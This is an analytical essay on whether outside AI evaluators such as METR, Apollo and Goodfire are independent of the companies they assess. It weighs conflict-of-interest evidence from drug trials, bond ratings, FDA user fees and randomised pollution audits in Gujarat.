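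Anthropic redacted nothing from that October review. METR made small changes after the company's feedback, mainly to wording, but kept its conclusions. The difference from November probably reflects access more than Anthropic's attitude, because the October reviewers had read only an internal risk report, while the November team had seen far more confidential data. A low number of redactions is therefore not a good sign of independence, since the evaluator may have seen little or written cautiously to avoid a veto.

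### Did METR go easy on Anthropic?

METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some of the best evidence of METR's independence. In May 2026, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-accelerated research (METR 2026). One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

METR criticised the next report too. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

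Part of the disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was speeding up the work, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic was less certain and called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

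These criticisms are stronger evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding is. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that its research is getting faster but are unlikely to welcome an evaluator's finding that its risk report was too reassuring. Anthropic also gave METR much more access after the critical review in May, so METR does not seem to have been punished for that criticism.

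In September, Gyges (2026) questioned in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* whether METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also said that it worked from a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR's critical reviews partly answer the concern about social ties, but they don't give METR any authority.

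### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has published the most detailed criticism of the forum's rules, in two articles. The first, from November 2026, is about who funds and staffs the evaluators, and the second, from December 2026, is about the wording of AEF-1. He complains that the standard, which has about 19 pages and 39 references, doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in medicine and other fields.

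Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1's checklist with an invented man called Andy, who starts an AI company with his sister. Andy gives her his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the AI company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he decides to write a favourable report. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

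He also cites the case of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report, which covers only current employment, did not mention Cunningham's earlier job. Disclosure rules at many academic journals cover a longer period, which at PNAS is the previous 48 months.

AEF-1's general rule requires evaluators to disclose relevant potential conflicts even if the checklist doesn't mention them. METR disclosed the job talks with Anthropic even though the employment question did not cover them. But each evaluator decides what is relevant, so two honest evaluators could decide differently about the same past job. Specific questions would make their reports easier to compare.

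Better wording would answer some of the objections, but others come from the way the field works and would be harder to address.

| Objection | Text or structure? | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1's employment question misses recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | Text | Questions about the last few years and about any job talks |
| The rule on control covers the tested company but not its competitors | Text | The same ban for competitors |
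| The checklist misses some relatives' interests | Text | Questions that name parents, siblings and other close relatives |
| The hope of future access can affect the current evaluation | Structure | Access that the company cannot withdraw |
| Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies | Both | Disclosure of the stakes, and money from other sources |

### Goodfire's ties to two rivals

An evaluator's independence can be affected by financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether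 Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Goodfire also has a possible reason to please OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire might encourage harsher findings about OpenAI, while the chance of a later sale to OpenAI might encourage milder ones, and the two effects may not cancel out.

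Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Hiring a specialist to improve a product is legitimate, but the public has less reason to treat the result as an independent check.

Panels that write medical guidelines follow stricter rules. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if the company has a product that competes with one the guideline discusses. Someone with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

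### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Bak-Coleman's more basic objection is that investors in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that people move between all three. He asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator's money came from a charity linked to oil wealth. Better wording in AEF-1 would not remove the evaluators' dependence on this funding.

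METR publishes a long list of donors, including foundations, pooled charitable funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but does not say which of them hold shares in AI companies. It bans donations from employees of the leading developers, but as worded, the ban does not cover outside investors. It therefore appears to allow donations from an investor with a large stake in Anthropic while barring them from an employee with a much smaller financial interest in the company.

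As with the UN panel's donors, it is hard to predict what result such a donor would want from an evaluation. But if the donor's AI shares rise in value, the donor has more to give, so the evaluator's future income may partly depend on the success of the industry it assesses.

Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and that former company employees have sold theirs. Both steps remove a personal gain. But a charity that holds AI shares has more to spend when their price rises, so an evaluator it funds still has an indirect interest in that price.

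Bak-Coleman's map of these ties warrants some caution, because he used AI extensively to make it and asked readers to report errors. People involved in the forum responded to his November article by pointing him to AEF-1. He criticised AEF-1 in a second article on 3 December 2026, so they have had little time to answer it.

Evaluators could easily ask large donors to declare their AI holdings, then publish the answers. Replacing those donors would be much harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. Evaluators would still depend on the industry under this plan, though less directly.

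### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluation in September 2026 and compared it to banking regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

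OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

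These terms give evaluators much more than METR had in its early work. Mowshowitz welcomes them but points out that OpenAI is offering access to only some internal resources, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's.

The forum's September letter, which more than 100 people signed, calls for more than either company has clearly agreed to. It says evaluators should have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, be able to speak directly to its board, and keep their funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions. It would allow redactions only to protect certain critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's right to redact was broader, covering any non-public information in METR's assessment, even though METR is a founding member of the forum.

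Embedding evaluators in a company can weaken their independence. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices will learn far more about its models, but they may also make friends there, start to see problems as the company does, or decide they want to stay.

### How nuclear inspectors differ

Bak-Coleman traces the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who work full-time at nuclear power plants. To reduce the risk of familiarity, the NRC has long moved its inspectors, normally after no more than seven years at one site. It also bars inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in companies on a list that covers much of the nuclear industry.

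AI evaluators could quite easily copy the ownership rule. A ban on shares in any leading AI developer would cover the assessed company and its competitors, and AEF-1 is weakest on competitors. The ban would still miss some financial ties, since the NRC's version does not cover shares held by an adult sister like Andy's.

Rotation would be harder to copy. Seven years is far longer than any current AI assignment, but there are only a few leading developers and a few organisations able to assess them, so the same people may return to the same company many times. Moving them between companies would help prevent close attachments, but it would also send people who know one developer's secrets to work inside a rival, which developers may refuse to accept.

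The most important difference between Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors and AI evaluators is who chooses them. An NRC inspector works for the government and has a legal right to be at the plant, and the operator cannot choose someone else after a critical report. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, negotiated the terms and can decline to invite them back. Even if METR adopted all of the NRC's rules on share ownership and rotation, the companies would still have this control.

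## Does the evidence from medicine carry over to AI evaluators?

A company's power to choose its own assessor would matter little if ties between the two never changed a finding. The best-known evidence that such ties change judgements comes from physicians, but testing an AI model is very different from prescribing a statin. The comparison between the two depends on five premises:

1. A benefit from an interested party can shift an honest expert's judgement.
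2. AI testing leaves room for that kind of judgement.
3. The company that provides the benefit would prefer one finding to another.
4. The benefit matters to the people who make the judgement.
5. Teamwork and written methods do not remove the shift.

If all five premises are true, evaluators will treat the companies that support them more favorably than they otherwise would. The difference could still be tiny, because the premises don't establish its size.

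### Where evaluators resemble physicians

The physician studies and the Munich experiments are good evidence that even a small benefit can shift a judgement. AI testers also have plenty of discretion, for example over how long to keep attacking a safeguard.

In both fields, a bad judgement mostly harms people other than the one who made it. Patients and insurers pay for a needlessly expensive drug, and the public faces the risks from a model whose safeguards are weaker than the testers thought. This similarity supports the comparison, because in Munich gifts had much more influence on people buying for a client than on those buying for themselves. But an evaluator has a reputation to lose. If criminals easily broke a safeguard that AISI had praised, many people would hear about it, whereas hardly anyone notices a single poor prescription.

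A drug company nearly always gains from another prescription, but it is harder to say which test results an AI company wants. It would want a test to find that its safeguards held, but a finding that its model is very good at hacking could attract customers, scrutiny from regulators, or both. The comparison with medicine is therefore stronger for tests of safeguards than for tests of capabilities, where a tester who wanted to please the company might not know which result to favour.

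### Where the comparison weakens

Physicians usually prescribe alone, many times a day, and seldom have to defend their choices to colleagues. AISI's testers work in teams on a few models and can write down their methods in advance.

Working in a team can help correct a bias that only some members have. If one tester favors OpenAI, the others can object. But a team cannot average out a bias that all its members share. If all the testers want the institute to receive the next model, they all have the same reason to word a criticism gently.

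Written methods have a similar limit. They can fix the tasks and the scoring before anyone sees a result, which makes it harder to change the standards afterward. They are less useful for deciding how much effort to put into testing, or whether to call a weakness "serious" or "notable" in the summary.

The biggest difference is that physicians personally benefit from the lunches companies buy them, whereas AISI's testers gain nothing personally from OpenAI's pledge, although they do need access to its models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the resources it needs, such as computing, funding and model access. In the twelve African projects it covers, evaluators who controlled only the design never had more than partial independence. In the two projects with high independence, the evaluators controlled both. The researchers treated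 a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasted, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company could withdraw them.

The researchers acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result is a good reason to worry more about access than about donations, but it does not show that evaluators who depend on a company reach more favorable conclusions about it.

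Physician studies therefore leave two of the premises in doubt: that a benefit to an institution influences the people who make its judgments, and that teams with written methods can still be influenced. Research on drug trials, bond ratings and drug regulation is more useful because in all three the money went to organisations.

### Drug trials that companies pay for

Clinical trials have teams, protocols and statistical plans, so they resemble AI testing more closely than prescribing does. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

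Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Data on side effects were too sparse to show whether the two groups differed.

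The industry studies did about as well as other studies on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and researchers unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks were missing something.

Bias may enter when the sponsor chooses the question. For example, a company can run a flawless trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Bias may also enter when authors write up the results, since conclusions matched results less often in industry studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Or companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Cochrane's reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but this kind of comparison can't fully rule out that last explanation.

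More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and about 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since trials of successful treatments are cited more often.

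Trials that made their full protocol available were no less likely to favour the sponsor. They did so 90% of the time, compared with 84% for other trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Published protocols are still useful because they let readers spot a badly chosen comparison, but they don't stop a sponsor from choosing one.

The medical evidence suggests that written methods may not be enough to protect AI evaluators from industry influence, since a test can follow its plan exactly and still use tasks that make a model look safe. However, a drug company has far more control over its trial than OpenAI has over AISI. In about 80% of the 409 trials, at least one author worked in industry. The closest AI equivalent is a company that tests its own model or hires a contractor to do it, so the trials are only weak evidence about a government institute with its own budget.

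### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four-year gap to measure the effect of the change by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A change in the economy or the bonds themselves should have moved both agencies' ratings, so a change in S&P's ratings alone would point to its new way of charging.

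When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

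That last detail makes the result hard to dismiss, because a conflict of interest should have the most effect where the most money is at stake, whereas a general change of policy at S&P would have raised all its ratings.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers a more favourable interpretation of the same events. It reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed reason is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better access to private information.

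Both accounts could be partly right. An agency that knows more about its clients can rank them more accurately and still rate the most valuable ones a little too generously. METR was in a similar position at Anthropic, where its staff saw confidential data and had a reason to want another invitation.

Investors also have interests of their own. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research which found that raters paid by an investor tended to favour that investor's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. S&P's investor-paid ratings before 1974 may therefore have been biased too. If so, Jiang and colleagues measured the difference between two kinds of payer, not between paid and neutral ratings.

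The bond ratings are the best evidence here that money paid to an organisation can change its judgements, even when the payment doesn't go to the person making them. They apply most directly to evaluators that charge the companies they test, such as Apollo, and less to AISI, which doesn't charge them.

### Drug-review fees and their deadlines

The FDA, the US drug regulator, is a closer match for AISI because it is a public body that judges companies' products. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it collect fees from drug companies. By the 2025 fiscal year, fees made up over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. The FDA and the industry renegotiate the terms in private every five years.

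The FDA is a good place to look for evidence that company money makes public officials lenient. But in return for company fees, the agency agreed to finish its reviews within a fixed time, so any change in its decisions after 1992 could be due to the fees, the time pressure or both.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the FDA's review deadlines in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). The FDA had six months to review a priority drug and, at first, twelve months for a standard one. Its target was to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten, and missing it put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. A priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak, and there was no such peak before the deadlines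 existed.

The researchers then examined what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. These estimates are very imprecise, since their standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals.

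FDA staff disputed this line of research from the start. They found mistakes in an earlier study by Carpenter and others, and Carpenter then published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. CTV News reported that the FDA's own count also showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

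In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the 2012 results and reported clear data errors and missing control variables. After correcting for these, they found no robust or significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist with an interest in defending the agency's record, though the criticism may still be right.

Other studies disagree about whether approval near the deadline predicts later problems. In an analysis of more than 200 drugs, reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, closeness to the deadline did not predict which drugs would have problems. But in a 2017 JAMA study of 222 drugs and biological treatments, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found significantly more safety problems after near-deadline approvals, according to Patient Care Online. One reason for the disagreement is that serious problems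 are rare. The analysis RAPS reported included only 11 withdrawals, so reclassifying a few drugs could change the result.

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) counted serious adverse reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. Faster reviews were associated with more reactions, but once Olson controlled for review speed, the fees that drug companies pay the FDA had little further association with reactions. This suggests that the fees affected safety mainly by speeding up reviews. The study covers only harm from approved drugs, so it can't show whether the fees made the FDA more willing to approve drugs that barely worked.

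Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush that the American fee law could not explain. Regulators in the US, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. No law required them to finish by the end of the year, but they seem to have wanted to complete pending work by then. In the US and Europe, where the researchers had safety data, drugs approved just before such informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects.

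The FDA's experience is poor evidence that officials approve products out of gratitude for fees. It is better, though still disputed, evidence that the conditions attached to money can matter more than the money itself.

Testing time is an obvious condition to watch for AI evaluators, because the developer decides when to hand over a model and when to release it. If AISI gets a model one week before launch, the developer has limited the testing without paying anything or asking for a favour. Rules about donations would not cover this, but evaluators could publish how long they had with each model and whether they ran out of time.

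### Could anyone spot a small bias?

AISI and METR have both published findings that companies would not have welcomed. This track record is only weak evidence that company support has not affected them, as a simple calculation shows.

The calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of any real evaluator's bias. Suppose an evaluator scores models for safety and passes those above a cut-off. The scores contain random error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose also that company support raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as credit analysts favoured their future employers.

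The last column of the table gives the number of decisions researchers would need from each group, evaluators with company support and evaluators without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Model's true position | Chance of passing without bias | Chance of passing with bias | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the cut-off | 50% | 54% | About 2,400 |
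| One standard deviation below | 15.9% | 18.4% | About 3,500 |
| Two standard deviations below | 2.3% | 2.9% | About 11,000 |

An evaluator that judged one model a week would need more than 90 years to make the 4,800 decisions that the easiest of these comparisons requires. Real evaluators also rarely give a simple pass or fail, and the models they judge differ in many ways, which would make the bias even harder to find.

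A large bias would be much easier to detect. If company support raised scores by one standard deviation, a model at the cut-off would pass 84% of the time instead of 50%, and about 26 decisions in each group would be enough to show the difference. METR's criticisms of Anthropic and AISI's success in breaking ChatGPT's safeguards are therefore useful evidence against a large bias, though they can't rule out a small one.

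A small bias causes most of its harm in close cases, where a developer also has the most reason to argue for a more favorable interpretation of the results. It may matter less for a plainly unsafe model, which would nearly always fail anyway. But it still raises that model's chance of passing by about a quarter, from 2.3% to 2.9%, which could be important if a mistake would be catastrophic.

Governments therefore shouldn't wait for proof of bias before adopting safeguards, because the proof may never come. For the same reason, a few harsh reports don't show that an evaluator needs no safeguards. It makes more sense to judge evaluators by the conditions they work under, such as who can withdraw their access and who edits their drafts.

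### What studies of AI evaluators have measured

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the Cochrane review, which could draw on thousands of trials with declared sponsors. Some research addresses related questions but does not measure how company money affects an evaluator's findings.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worried about firms that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. They pointed out that Scale was evaluating the models of two of its customers, OpenAI and the AI company Cohere. Such a firm has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients. It could also favour them by accident, because the people who write the training answers may prefer models that answer the way they do.

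The researchers simulated the accidental kind of favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the expert staff of two rival firms, and each answered 10,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new prompts, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged which response was better.

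As judge, GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the same copy 39.1% of the time. The choice of judge therefore changed the result by 11.6 percentage points, although neither judge had an incentive to skew it.

The experiment shows that a firm with two roles could produce biased rankings in good faith. But no one was paid, and AI models stood in for the human experts, so it didn't test the effects of gratitude or the fear of losing a client. Bansal and Maini noted that they did not see the effect in Scale's actual rankings.

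### A test that evaluators could run

Researchers could get around the shortage of models by studying individual judgements. A single evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts of a model's answers, and someone has to decide how harmful many of them are. An experiment could work as follows:

1. An outside research team collects transcripts of borderline answers and removes anything that identifies the model.
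2. It labels each transcript at random with the name of a company that supports the evaluator or one that does not.
3. Professional testers score how harmful each answer is, with both kinds of label mixed together.
4. The team compares the average scores for the two labels, using a method of analysis that it published in advance.

Because the labels are random, a consistent difference between the scores could not come from the answers. But researchers would need several companies of each kind, since testers might think one company makes safer models than another.

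The study would need a manageable number of testers. Detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in scores, rather than in pass-or-fail decisions, takes about 1,600 judgements for each kind of label. Forty testers could provide these by scoring 80 transcripts each. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and other institutes in the international network could contribute staff too. The study would need more testers if the labels affected some people much more than others.

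The testers would have to agree beforehand to a study that might mislead them about some details. That could make them more careful than usual, so a finding of no bias would be only mildly reassuring. They would also know that the institute could not lose access to a real model because of a harsh score in an experiment.

The same method could test whether a company's name affects how evaluators word their conclusions. Analysts at several institutes would receive identical results under different company names and write a one-paragraph summary. Readers who did not know which name each analyst had seen would then rate how severe the summaries were.

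Neither experiment would measure how hard testers try to break a model, which may be where leniency is easiest to hide. To measure this, institutes with different ties to a developer could test the same model separately and record their hours and methods. The international network has already published three joint testing exercises. The UK and Singapore led the most recent, from July 2025, and Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office also ran tests, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Comparing so few institutes could reveal only large differences in effort. An experiment that randomly changed who chose and paid the evaluators, as one in the Indian state of Gujarat did with auditors, would be more convincing, but it would need many more AI evaluators than exist today.

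## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well did they work?

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. Because a random draw decided which factories got the new system, their experiment is the best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays an assessor.

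### How factories bought their own audits

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the study hired a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and boiler smoke, and report the results to the factory and the regulator.

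This system already had several safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

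### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit.
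3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

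### False passes and real pollution

The table shows how often readings were within the legal limit. The figures for the new system are approximate because they combine the researchers' estimates.

| Share of readings within the limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

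The new system removed about 80% of the false passes. Under the old one, auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers. They reported 73% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. A narrow pass was probably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a perfect one.

Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell in that narrow band, compared with 14% of the re-checks, so some auditors were probably still inventing results.

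A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

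A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on false passes.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on an AI model might change much less, because neither AISI nor its American counterpart can punish a developer.

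### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover the work. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked could keep the extra money without doing better work. And if factories can still choose their auditors, re-checks may not be enough to outweigh the business an auditor gains by being lenient.

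There is some tentative evidence about individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at factories in the system rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, while reports from the other factories barely changed. This suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing wasn't random, so something else could have caused the rise. The re-checks may also have helped, since audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately at the factories that still hired them directly.

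The experiment rules out the possibility that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors, because the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and a reading from the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to pass under the new system.

### From a trial to a rule

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence them, and the factory pays a fixed cost. J-PAL gives no results for the statewide scheme. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits could fade, for example if the people re-checking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

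India followed with national rules in August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They require random assignment of auditors and bar auditors from accepting gifts or auditing a project in which they have a financial interest. But the rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. If officials read that clause broadly, companies could again choose their own auditors.

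### Restrictions on gifts and sales visits

A simpler safeguard, tested in medicine, is to keep gifts away from the person making the decision. In a 2017 JAMA study, Ian Larkin and colleagues examined 19 US academic medical centres that restricted visits from drug sales representatives between 2006 and 2011. They compared changes in prescribing by 2,126 physicians at these centres with changes among 24,593 similar physicians whom the policies did not cover.

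Before the restrictions, the drugs that representatives promoted had an average market share of 19.3%. Afterwards, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points more than it did among the comparison physicians, a relative fall of about 9%. Drugs that representatives did not promote gained 0.84 points. The 9% fall is fairly close to the 7% fall in new prescriptions of branded statins after the federal disclosure law, although the two studies measured different things.

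More comprehensive policies seemed to have more effect. Eleven centres limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the building and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, but at only one of the other eight centres, whose policies lacked at least one of these parts. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the centres chose their own policies, and those with strict rules may also have been doing other things to change how their physicians prescribe.

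Restrictions may also have lasting effects on people who train under them. In a 2013 BMJ study, Marissa King and colleagues studied graduates of 14 US medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared how often physicians who graduated before and after the restrictions prescribed three new psychiatric drugs instead of older alternatives in 2008 and 2009. They used graduates of similar schools without such policies to account for general changes over time.

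| New drug | Type | Odds ratio for graduates who had trained under restrictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine | Stimulant | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.88 |
| Paliperidone | Antipsychotic | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Antidepressant | 1.54 | 0.79 to 3.03 |

The effects on the first two drugs look large, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects could be modest. The study found no clear effect for desvenlafaxine. The two studies give decent evidence that gift restrictions reduce prescribing of promoted drugs, but they don't show that patients became healthier.

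An AI evaluator could easily copy a ban on personal gifts. The limits on sales visits would be much harder to copy, because a hospital can do without drug representatives but testers need to talk to the engineers who built the model. The evaluator could still keep the AI company's policy and sales staff away from the testers, and have someone else negotiate access and funding.

### Does changing the auditor help?

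Compulsory rotation limits how long an auditor can work for the same client. A new auditor has no old friendships to protect and may notice things that the last one missed. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms, but Congress required only that the partner leading the audit change every five years.

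That weaker rule seems to have had little effect on audit quality. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential data from the US audit regulator and found little evidence that audits got worse over a partner's five years or improved when a new partner took over. New partners did spend more hours on the work at first.

A study of partner rotation in China was more encouraging. In 2014, Lennox, Wu and Zhang reported that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon review the work has a reason to be careful, so part of the benefit may come before the new partner takes over.

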